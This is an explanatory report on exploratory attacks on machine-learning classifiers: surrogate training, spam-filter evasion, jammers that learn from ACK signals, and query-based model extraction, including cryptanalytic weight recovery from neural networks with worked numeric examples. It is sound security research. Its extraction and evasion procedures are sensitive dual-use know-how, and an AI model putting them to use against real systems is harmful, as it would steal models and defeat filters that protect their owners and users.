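# Exploratory attacks on machine learning: copying a target's decision rule before attacking it, in wireless and security systems

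## What an exploratory attack is and how it is classified

An exploratory attack targets a machine-learning system after it has been trained. The attacker watches what the system does, or sends it inputs and records the outputs, without interfering with its training. For example, a jammer near a radio that shares a channel with other traffic can start by listening. In each short time slot, it records how much power it measured on the channel and whether the radio's receiver confirmed that a packet had arrived, and it trains its own model on these records. Once the model predicts well enough which slots will carry a successful packet, the jammer transmits only in those slots, because transmitting all the time would drain its power and make it easy to find.

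The same two steps occur outside wireless systems. A spammer can train an imitation of a mail filter, test messages on it privately, and send the real filter only those that pass. In neither case does the attacker touch the target's software or training data. The attacker first learns from outside how the target decides, then uses that knowledge to do harm.

### Classifiers and copies of classifiers

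A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns f(x), one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of measurements, called features. Security systems mostly use two classes, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, while a radio that checks a channel classifies it as "busy" or "idle". Training selects f from a family of candidate functions by keeping errors low on examples whose classes are known. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the inputs f maps to 0 from those it maps to 1, and anyone who knows where it lies can predict the class f will return for any input.

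Most classifiers compute a score, often a probability, before they return a class, called the label. A mail filter may compute a spam probability of 0.93 but show its user only the word "spam". An attacker who sees only the label learns which side of the decision boundary an input is on. Seeing the score also gives the attacker some idea of how far the input is from the boundary.

The target is the model or system whose decisions the attacker wants to learn. The surrogate is the attacker's own model, which imitates or predicts those decisions; papers also call it a substitute, shadow or inferred model. It is trained on inputs paired with the target's answers, whether or not those answers are true, so a good surrogate reproduces the target's mistakes too. A model's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the true answer, while a surrogate's fidelity is the share on which it gives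 the same answer as the target. Suppose a spam filter classifies 90 of 100 test messages correctly. A surrogate that repeats the filter's answer on all 100 has a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent, while one that gives the true answer on all 100 has a fidelity of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 100 per cent. The first is more useful to an attacker who wants to know which spam the filter will miss, because it repeats the filter's errors.

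Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. If nearly all ordinary mail lies far from the filter's decision boundary, a surrogate can agree with the filter on nearly all of it and still misplace the boundary, which a spammer needs to locate accurately. Functional equivalence, in the strict sense, means agreement on every input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the phrase more loosely for a model that differs from the original but performs similarly at the same task.

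A surrogate can be useful without being exact because of transferability, the tendency of an attack designed on one model to work on another. An attacker can inspect every part of the surrogate, use it to compute a small change to an input that flips the surrogate's answer, and then present the changed input to the target. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe that a second model often misclassifies such inputs too, even if it was trained on different data. The reason is not settled. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers which found that models trained for the same task learn intersecting decision boundaries. They also cite work by Demontis and colleagues that traced the success of transferred attacks to the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

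### The three axes of Barreno and colleagues

The word "exploratory" comes from a taxonomy that a group at Berkeley sketched in 2006 and worked out in full four years later. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks on a classifier along three axes, which they treat as independent of one another:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the model learns through control over training data. An exploratory attack exploits misclassifications and does not affect training.
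- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful input past the classifier as a false negative. An availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually through false positives.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input. An indiscriminate attack concerns any of a broad class of inputs.

Each of the three axes has two options, which gives eight classes of attack. However, Barreno and colleagues add that each axis is a spectrum, especially specificity.

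A spammer can pursue the same aim with a causative or an exploratory attack. In the causative version, the spammer sends harmless messages before the campaign that contain the same words as the planned sales pitch in a different order. A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it retrains on the harmless messages, it learns to let the pitch through. In the exploratory version, which Barreno and colleagues call "the shifty spammer", the spammer leaves the filter as it is and changes the message by disguising telltale words, replacing them with rarer synonyms, or adding words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one particular message to deliver, and indiscriminate if the spammer has several campaigns and will settle for whichever variant passes, although the many trial messages may look suspicious. The spammer needs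 a way to find out whether a message got through, and a heavily disguised advertisement sells less.

Barreno and colleagues give an example of an exploratory availability attack that goes by two names in the same paper, "the mistaken identity" and "the unwanted reply". The attacker sends out a large spam campaign with the victim's address in the sender field. Bounced messages, holiday replies and angry complaints then flood the victim's inbox until the legitimate mail is too hard to find. The attack is targeted if the spammer is after one particular inbox and indiscriminate if any inbox at some organisation will do. The example fits the category poorly, because the replies are not spam, so a filter that lets them in has made no error, and because the attacker neither learns nor needs to learn anything about the filter. Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on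 the learning component of a system are uncommon, and suspect that someone who wants denial of service and has no control over training will find easier ways to cause it. They can offer only hypothetical cases, such as an attacker who forges intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate host, so that an intrusion prevention system blocks the host.

The jammer also fits loosely near this cell. It denies service by corrupting a packet with noise, though the radio may have correctly classified the channel as idle. Plain jamming is one of those easier routes, and the surrogate saves the jammer power by predicting when noise will be useful.

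### The game between attacker and defender

Barreno and colleagues also write the contest down as a game. The exploratory version runs as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A for producing the inputs that the classifier will face.
3. A training set X comes from a fixed distribution P_train, and training yields the classifier f = H(X).
4. The procedure A uses what the attacker can find out about X and f to produce a new distribution P_eval, and an evaluation set E comes from P_eval.
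5. The defender pays Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y) in E, where y is the true label and C assigns a cost to each combination of input, answer and truth.

For simplicity, the game assumes that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. C assigns high costs to false negatives in an integrity attack, to false positives in an availability attack, and to only a few inputs in a targeted attack. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes P_train and therefore influences f. An exploratory attacker cannot change f and can act only on E.

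An ordinary accuracy test gives little protection in this game. Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the inputs seen in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Here the attacker chooses P_eval to break that assumption and concentrate the inputs where f is wrong.

How well the attacker can do this depends on the information available to A. The attacker may know X and f completely, but more often knows part of the training data or only the kind of classifier. A may also gather information as it runs by using the classifier as an oracle that labels whatever it receives, which Barreno and colleagues call a "probing attack". Probing is optional in their scheme because an attacker with enough prior knowledge can find costly inputs without it.

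The learning step that matters for the jammer is thus part of the procedure A, and the game assigns it no separate cost. An attacker who has copied a filter perfectly but not yet used the copy has caused no false negatives or false positives. Accordingly, when Barreno and colleagues survey earlier papers, they classify Lowd and Meek's algorithm for reverse-engineering a classifier as an exploratory integrity attack, based on the evasion it makes possible.

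### Privacy as a third violation

A year later, members of the same group, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), revised the scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, keeping the three axes and adding a third kind of security violation. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains information from the learner that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users, for instance by using a filter's responses to infer confidential information in its training data. They discuss privacy separately from integrity and availability because they regard it as different in kind. A classifier can reveal its training data without producing any false negatives or false positives.

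Huang and colleagues also reworded the influence axis in 2011. In the 2010 definition, an exploratory attacker exploited mistakes and might probe along the way. Under the short 2011 definition, exploratory attacks still do not alter training, but their purpose is to discover information about the detector or its training data, using other techniques "such as probing the detector". The older description also appears a few lines later, where an exploratory attacker sends new inputs and may observe the decisions on them, so the paper supports both readings.

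The game changed less, but it now has separate attack procedures for the training data and the evaluation data, and an exploratory attacker does not use the first. The definition of an availability attack also changed. It used to mean denial of service, usually through false positives, and now means causing so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Huang and colleagues report that known attacks on deployed spam filters at the time tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, which either disguised the spam or padded it with innocent content.

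Even with this addition, model copying has no obvious category. Someone who works out a spam filter's decision boundary learns nothing about the filter's users, but does learn something its owner would like to keep secret. A broader notion of privacy later covered this case.

### Competing meanings of "exploratory"

Later authors took the word in several directions, and two papers that both report an exploratory attack may describe quite different things.

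The 2010 definition is the broadest. It counts any attack that does not interfere with training as exploratory, including evasion, in which the attacker gives a trained model an input designed to be misclassified. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a framework first published in a journal in 2014, focus on evasion and define an exploratory attack as one that exploits knowledge of the trained classifier to cause misclassifications. By this definition, an attacker who is still acquiring that knowledge has not yet begun the attack.

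Researchers who write about wireless systems, by contrast, generally use "exploratory attack" or "inference attack" to mean the learning step itself, in which an attacker trains a surrogate on what it can observe of the target. Jamming, evasion and poisoning are separate attacks that come afterwards and use the surrogate.

Papernot and colleagues use "exploratory" in two ways within one survey. In the introduction, they divide attacks on a trained model into exploratory attacks, which induce particular outputs, and oracle attacks, which extract the model. Under this division, copying a classifier is an oracle attack, not an exploratory one. A few pages later, in their threat model, they use the term for all attacks at inference time, when the trained model is in use, including reconnaissance that only collects evidence about the model. An oracle attack is then one of several techniques for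 an attacker without inside knowledge, who submits crafted inputs and observes the outputs. They also list surrogates built from leaked training data under attacks on the training phase, although the attacker has altered nothing.

A recent usage is close to the wireless one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a review of how developers document their models, divides all attacks into exploratory and exploitative. Exploratory attacks, which include model stealing and inferring facts about training data, are meant to extract information without causing disruption. Exploitative attacks, which include both poisoning and evasion, are meant to disrupt. This scheme drops the distinction that mattered most in 2010, between attacks that tamper with training and those that do not. Appel also describes exploratory attacks as passive, which fits their aim but not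 their method, since an attacker may have to send a model a great many queries to steal it through its public interface.

NIST has dropped "exploratory" from its glossary, and the entries given by Vassilev and colleagues do not include "causative" either. In place of the influence axis, they separate training-time from deployment-time attacks, and the deployment-time attacks roughly correspond to the exploratory attacks of 2010. "Oracle" is also gone. It was still a keyword in NIST's 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) superseded that draft, and the 2025 glossary has an entry for "query access" instead. Classification by stage is now common elsewhere too. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for rating the risks to a given system, sorts attacks by objective, stage, specificity,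 the attacker's knowledge, and whether the attack is digital or physical.

The NIST scheme classifies model extraction, the copying of a model's parameters or behaviour from its outputs, as a privacy compromise, alongside the reconstruction of training data, membership inference and property inference. Vassilev and colleagues explain that in traditional computer security the term would be "confidentiality", but the field has tended to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as secrets about the people in its data. They also note that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks. The jammer and the careful spammer both use it this way.

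In the rest of this report, "exploratory attack" means an attack that does not alter training, and mainly one that learns how the target decides. The first part follows the 2010 definition, and the second follows the emphasis of the wireless papers. The report uses the terms "evasion" and "causative attack" separately, although "poisoning" is now the more common word for a causative attack.

### What the attacker wants, knows and sees

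"Learning about the target" covers several aims, and success at one does not imply success at another.

The most modest aim is to copy the decision rule well enough to predict the target's answers. That is all a jammer or a spammer needs, and a surrogate with a very different design will do. A more ambitious attacker wants the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, or the architecture, perhaps because the model is valuable. Scores help this attacker a great deal. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and colleagues in which each input and its class probabilities give an equation in the unknown parameters. The attacker solves these equations, but the method does not scale when the target returns only labels. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible. This is plausible because, for example, swapping two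 units in a neural network's hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves every output the same, so the attacker cannot tell from any set of answers which arrangement the owner has.

Other attackers want to learn about the training data. Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in it, which can be damaging in itself if, say, the model was trained on a study of patients with a rare disease. One widely used method, from Yeom and colleagues, relies on the fact that training reduces the model's error, or loss, on the records it sees. The attacker computes the loss on the record in question and calls the record a member if that loss is below the average loss on training examples. Shokri and colleagues instead trained many models of their own on the same task, knowing which records each had seen, and then trained a classifier to distinguish a model's response to a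 record it had seen from its response to a new one. The models trained on the same task are called "shadow models", which is one reason to prefer "surrogate" for a copy made to plan an evasion or jamming attack.

Model inversion infers a model's inputs from its outputs. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced it on a model that predicts the right dose of a medicine. With access to the model and a patient's stable dose, they recovered genetic information about the patient. Papernot and colleagues are cautious about this result because dose and genes correlate strongly, so the model may have contributed little. They also note that inversion generally yields an average picture of a class rather than an actual training record, so the threat to privacy is convincing mainly where each class is a single person, as in face recognition. Property inference is about the data set as a whole, such as the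 fraction of records that share a sensitive attribute.

Attackers differ in what they know beforehand as well as in what they want. Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may know about: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and type of decision function, the parameters, and whatever feedback the classifier gives. An attacker with full knowledge mounts a white-box attack, while one who knows little or nothing and can only send queries mounts a black-box attack. Grey-box attacks cover the wide range in between, where the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data that resemble the training set. Authors differ on how much knowledge to assume. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, and say they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one.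 Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only interfaces that anyone may use. A black-box attacker can still use white-box methods by building a surrogate, a model it knows completely, and running them on that.

The last distinction is between querying and observing. A query is an input that the attacker chooses and sends to the target to see the answer. The attacker can choose inputs near the suspected boundary, where the answers are most informative, and how many queries it needs is a theoretical question. An observer has to use whatever inputs occur. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, an insider has access to the model that separates attacks from normal network traffic, while an eavesdropper has only recordings of the traffic. The eavesdropper is the weaker adversary, but it sends no queries, so a defence that counts or inspects queries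 does not work against it.

The jammer is an observer. It measures the channel from its own position rather than the radio's, does not choose how busy the channel is, and never sees the output of the radio's classifier.

### Terms from wireless communication

A cognitive radio senses the spectrum to decide when to transmit. The idea arose because licence holders often leave their frequencies idle, and an unlicensed radio could use the gaps if it gave way whenever the licence holder returned. Spectrum sensing means measuring the power received on a channel to judge whether the channel is idle or busy. The simplest version averages the power over a short interval and compares the average with a threshold. A radio that uses machine learning replaces the threshold with a classifier, whose features might be the last several power readings, to pick up patterns in the other traffic.

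Whether a packet then arrives intact depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR, at the receiver:

SINR = S / (N + I)

Here S is the received power of the wanted signal, N is the noise that is always present, and I is the total power received from all other transmitters. Engineers usually state the ratio in decibels, as 10 times its base-10 logarithm. Suppose the wanted signal has a received power of 20 units, the noise is 1 unit, and the receiver needs a ratio of at least 5 to decode a packet. On an idle channel the SINR is 20, about 13 decibels, and the packet gets through. If a jammer adds 4 units of interference at the receiver, the ratio drops to 20 / (1 + 4) = 4, about 6 decibels, and the packet is lost. A jammer can therefore block a packet with less received power than the signal, but it has to transmit while the packet is arriving.

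When a packet arrives correctly, the receiver sends back a short acknowledgement, called an ACK. If no ACK arrives, the transmitter treats the packet as lost and may resend it. In each slot, the radio first senses the channel. If it classifies the channel as idle, it transmits and then waits for the ACK. An eavesdropper can often recognise an ACK even if it can't read the packet, because the ACK is short and comes at a predictable time.

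This gives the jammer its training labels, though they are not quite the labels of the radio's classifier. An ACK means that the radio judged the channel idle and transmitted, and that the SINR was high enough. If there is no ACK, the radio may have judged the channel busy, had nothing to send, or sent a packet that failed. A surrogate trained on ACKs therefore predicts successful transmissions and does not strictly copy the radio's classifier. This helps the jammer, since a packet that would have failed anyway is not worth jamming.

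Wireless papers therefore measure such a surrogate by two error rates instead of by fidelity. A misdetection occurs when the jammer fails to predict a transmission that would succeed, so the packet gets through. A false alarm occurs when the jammer predicts a success where there would have been none, and so wastes power. (The same terms describe errors in spectrum sensing itself, where a misdetection means taking a busy channel for an idle one.) The false-alarm rate is a share of the slots without a successful packet, so the share of the jammer's transmissions that are wasted can be much higher. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 slots would carry a successful packet. A surrogate that flags 180 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800 has a misdetection rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The jammer then transmits in 260 slots and wastes 80 of those transmissions, close to a third.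 Depending on how much power it has, the jammer can move the threshold on the surrogate's score to reduce one error while increasing the other.

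## Theory: how many answers it takes to copy a classifier

The number of answers an attacker needs to copy a classifier depends mainly on how much each answer reveals and on who chooses the inputs. It is lowest for a simple model that returns exact probabilities to anyone who queries it.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is one of the most common classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total z into a probability:

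p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

Suppose the target is a logistic model with two features, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. The attacker knows the model type and the number of features, but not the weights or bias, and sends three inputs.

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

Taking the log-odds of each answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverses the last step of the model and gives z. At (0, 0) both features are zero, so z is just the bias, 0.5. At (1, 0) z is 2.5, which is the bias plus the first weight, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. At (0, 1) z is −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and three answers are enough to recover the whole model.

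A logistic model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and each answer gives one linear equation in them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, conclude that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, provided no equation follows from the others. They trained logistic models on public two-class data sets and recovered every one with d + 1 queries, 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than 10^-9 on average. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set. The inputs can be random, and the attacker can send them all in one batch, because no query depends on an earlier answer.

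With more than two classes or a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to solve them approximately by adjusting a surrogate until its probabilities match the ones returned. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a neural network with 2,225 parameters. With 1,112 queries, the surrogate had a fidelity of 98.2 per cent on test data but only 94.3 per cent on inputs drawn evenly from the whole feature space. With 11,125 queries, five per parameter, both figures exceeded 99.9 per cent. Even so, the search can end at a surrogate that fits the returned probabilities well but differs from the target. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation-solving usually takes one to four queries per parameter and requires knowing the architecture.

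### Finding the boundary from labels alone

If a two-class target returns only labels, each answer carries at most one bit. With N answers, an attacker can distinguish at most 2^N candidate models, so recovering k parameters to b binary digits each takes at least k × b queries in the worst case, whatever the method.

An attacker also cannot learn the overall scale of a linear classifier's weights and bias from labels alone. Weights (4, −2) with bias 1 give the same boundary, 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5 = 0, as weights (2, −1) with bias 0.5, so the attacker cannot distinguish the two models with any number of labels. The attacker can still find the boundary by bisection.

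If two inputs have different labels, the boundary crosses the line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. In the example, (0, 0) is in class 1 and (0, 3) is in class 0. The midpoint, (0, 1.5), is in class 0, so the boundary lies between 0 and 1.5 on the second feature. Three more queries narrow this to between 0.375 and 0.5625, and the true value is 0.5. Each query halves the interval, so it is about 0.003 wide after ten queries and about 0.000003 wide after twenty. A similar search along the first feature finds the point (−0.25, 0), and the line through the two points is the boundary. With d features, the attacker needs d such points, each found by a separate bisection.

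This is slower than solving equations, but still feasible. Tramèr and colleagues report label-only attacks that matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of the input space, using up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

### Evading a classifier without copying all of it

A spammer wants a message that passes the filter and still sells the product, and has no use for the boundary beyond that. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, built a theory around this aim, which they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker can query any input, and starts with one input that the classifier c labels malicious and one that it labels benign. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse x is for the attacker than the ideal message. The minimal adversarial cost is

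MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all inputs x with c(x) = 0

A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a family of cost functions if some algorithm always finds a benign-labelled input of minimal cost with polynomially many queries. "Polynomially many" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the lengths needed to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs. The family is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm, also with polynomially many queries, always finds a benign-labelled input that costs at most k times the minimum.

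Lowd and Meek first prove that linear classifiers with continuous features are (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε > 0 when the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. Their algorithm starts from the malicious input and changes one feature at a time to its value in the benign input until the label flips. It then bisects on the last feature changed to get close to the decision boundary, takes one step of known size away from the boundary, and measures how far each other feature has to move to cross back. A feature with a larger weight needs a smaller move, so these distances give the relative weights.

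The attacker then needs to change only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. In the logistic example, an attacker who wants to send (1, 0) must bring z down from 2.5 to 0, either by changing the first feature by 1.25 or by changing the second by 2.5. If both features cost the same per unit, changing the first costs less. If the first costs three times as much per unit, changing the second costs less, 2.5 rather than 3.75.

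In this case the attacker does copy the weights. With Boolean features, such as whether a word is present, that can be infeasible. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Their proof uses a classifier whose weights are all whole numbers except one, which is between 0 and 1. The feature with that weight can change the label only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a subset is a well-known hard problem.

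Yet the same classifiers are 2-learnable when every change counts equally. The attacker starts from the benign message and compares it with the spam it wants to send. It undoes differences one at a time, as long as the message is still labeled benign, then tries to replace two differences with one under the same condition. When neither step works, the message has at most twice as many differences from the spam as the best possible message. The attacker may still not know which of the remaining words matter.

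Some classifiers have no such shortcut. Lowd and Meek describe a Boolean rule that labels only two inputs benign. An attacker who knows the worse of the two may have to try up to 2^n combinations of n features to find the other.

They also tested the Boolean algorithm on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the successful runs came within 17 per cent of the minimal cost, and the worst was 50 per cent above it, which is within the factor of two that the theory allows. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Using a list of 1,000 common words instead reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures leave out the 16.3 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of maximum-entropy runs in which the attacker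 never found a first word that mattered.

### Convex classifiers

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers for which the gap between evading and copying is wider. A classifier is convex-inducing if either its malicious set or its benign set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, and so does an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere around normal traffic. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof by Rademacher and Goyal that learning a general convex set can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features, and they show that near-optimal evasion can take far fewer.

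Suppose the malicious set is convex and the cost is again a weighted sum of changes. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each differing from the ideal input in one feature. If the classifier labels every corner malicious, then by convexity the whole diamond is malicious, and evasion must cost more than C. If any corner is benign, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. The attacker can therefore test whether C is too low with at most 2D queries, and can search for the lowest evasion cost by bisecting on C.

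Suppose there are 100 features and the attacker knows that the smallest change that evades the classifier is between 1 and 1,000 units. In seven rounds, using at most 1,400 queries, the attacker can find a change within 10 per cent of that minimum. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as there are features, here 100. At the end the attacker knows one good input and very little about the rest of the boundary. Many different classifiers would have given the same answers, and the input evades all of them.

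The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures distance from the message it wants to send. With ordinary straight-line distance, the inputs within a given distance form a ball, which has no corners to test. Nelson and colleagues prove that the number of queries must then grow exponentially with the number of features, D, in the worst case. For 100 features and a 10 per cent margin, their formula gives more than 10^37 queries. When the benign set is the convex one, their algorithm needs a polynomial number of queries, growing roughly as D^5, which is on the order of ten billion for 100 features. They also note that queries which all radiate from the attacker's desired message make its intentions easy to infer.

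### How a neural network leaks its weights

Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive or 0 otherwise. As long as no neuron's total changes sign, the network is a linear function of its input. Its slope changes only at critical points, where some neuron's total passes through zero.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) use these points to recover the weights. They compare the task to breaking a cipher, where the parameters are the secret key and the queries are messages the attacker chooses to have encrypted. Suppose one neuron computes 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5 and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. When the neuron switches on, the slope of the network's output changes by 3 × 2 = 6 along the first feature and by 3 × (−1) = −3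 along the second. All other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides of the critical point, so their contributions cancel when the attacker subtracts one side's slope from the other's. The attacker does not know the factor of 3, but the ratio of 6 to −3 gives the weights up to a common multiple. The attacker can then work out the bias, because the neuron's total is zero at the critical point. A positive multiple does not matter, because doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged.

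The sign is harder to recover. A neuron that computes −2·x1 + x2 − 0.5 switches on where the first one switches off, and produces the same change of slope. If the layers do not widen with depth and the attacker can reach the necessary internal values, it can compute one input that pushes the neuron's total up and another that pushes it down, while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. Only one of these inputs changes the output, and which one it is reveals the sign. In the general case, the number of queries needed by the method of Carlini and colleagues grows only linearly, but the number of computing steps grows exponentially.

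To find critical points, the attacker follows a random line through the input space and compares the slopes at the two ends of an interval. If the slopes differ, a neuron switches somewhere in the interval, and the attacker locates the point by bisection. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) explains that the attacker does not know at first which neuron or layer a point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues treat every point as if it came from the first layer. Points from the same first-layer neuron give the same weight ratios, while points from deeper layers give ratios that don't recur, so the attacker keeps only the ratios that do.

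Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can account for it mathematically and repeat the procedure on the second. At any given input, about half of the neurons in a layer are off and output nothing, so one critical point reveals only some of the weights of a neuron in a later layer. The attacker collects several points for the same neuron and uses the weights that those points share to put all the weights on the same scale. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still describes the same steps of locating, aligning and combining partial observations.

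Carlini and colleagues measure success by a graded version of functional equivalence. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if |f(x) − g(x)| is at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. The worst-case errors below are values of ε for δ = 0, so they cover every input in the range tested. Layer sizes are listed from the input to the single output.

| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case error |
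|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10^-12 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10^-8 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10^-13 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10^-9 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 4 × 10^-8 |

The largest extraction took less than an hour. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues used about 1.2 million queries on the same network, but its copy had a worst-case error of about 34, far too large for an exact replica. The extracted networks are small, and those with more than one hidden layer are very small. Attacks on production language models, which are far larger, have recovered only parts of them.

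### From exact scores to labels

The 2020 attack took exponential time to recover the signs and needed exact numerical outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) published a polynomial-time attack that still needed numerical outputs. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe their attack as the first functionally equivalent extraction from labels alone. It finds points on the decision boundary and works out the linear function that the network computes around each. Every pattern of active and inactive neurons gives a different linear function and so reveals a different part of the weights. n + 1 well-chosen patterns are enough to reconstruct a network with n neurons. The experiments covered networks with up to about 100,000 parameters and took several hours on a single processor core.

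Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, then claimed that extraction also takes polynomial time when the attacker sees only labels. Their attack finds places where the decision boundary bends because a neuron switches on or off, and must sort them by neuron. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), this sorting was the bottleneck, and an algebraic test that needs less computation speeds up the extraction by several orders of magnitude. The experiments covered fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s.

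In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that the label-only attack is always polynomial. They argue that the attacker has to see neurons in both states, and that switches between those states become exponentially harder to observe through labels in deeper layers. This objection matters most for deep networks, which companies have the most reason to protect. Work continues on the sign problem, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), and on targets whose architecture the attacker does not know, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026).

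### Testing the assumptions

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues assumed a known architecture, freely chosen inputs, complete outputs, 64-bit arithmetic, a single output value and ReLU units. They considered only the ReLU units fundamental. Later attacks confirm that complete outputs are not fundamental, but the other conditions are harder to do without in practice.

Exact arithmetic matters far more for neural networks than for logistic regression. If the logistic model in the first example rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker still recovers weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. The network attack estimates slopes by subtracting answers at nearly identical inputs, but those answers will usually be the same once rounded to two decimals. Even with 64-bit arithmetic, Carlini and colleagues found that errors of about one in a million in the first layer grew to one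 in ten thousand in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. They had to add a step that doubles the number of correct digits in each layer before attacking the next.

Noise especially harms bisection, because one wrong label early on permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If the target mislabels a tenth of queries at random, repeating each query five times and taking the majority label cuts the error to under 1 per cent, but requires five times as many queries. Repetition does not help if the target always returns the same wrong label for a given input.

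The attacker may not be able to choose inputs freely either. All these proofs assume it can query any point in the feature space, but a spammer has to write an actual email that produces the desired features, which Nelson and colleagues call generally difficult. The three million queries for the largest network would also take more than three days if sent one after another at a tenth of a second per answer, roughly what Tramèr and colleagues measured on Amazon's service. The target has to stay the same throughout. Huang and colleagues point out that security systems typically retrain at intervals, and answers from before and after a retraining come from two different models.

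### What an eavesdropper can still learn

The jammer only observes, so it cannot bisect, test the corners of a diamond or steer a network towards a critical point, and the query bounds for those methods do not apply to it. The logistic attack comes closest to working because its inputs can be random. An observer with d + 1 sufficiently varied inputs and their exact probabilities could solve the equations, but the jammer sees neither the inputs nor the probabilities.

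An attacker who cannot choose the inputs needs many more answers, even without noise. Suppose a classifier has one feature between 0 and 1 and a threshold somewhere in the middle. Ten chosen queries locate the threshold to within an interval of 0.001. If the inputs arrive at random, the interval between the nearest examples on either side of the threshold is about 2/n wide after n examples, so the attacker needs about 2,000 examples for the same precision.

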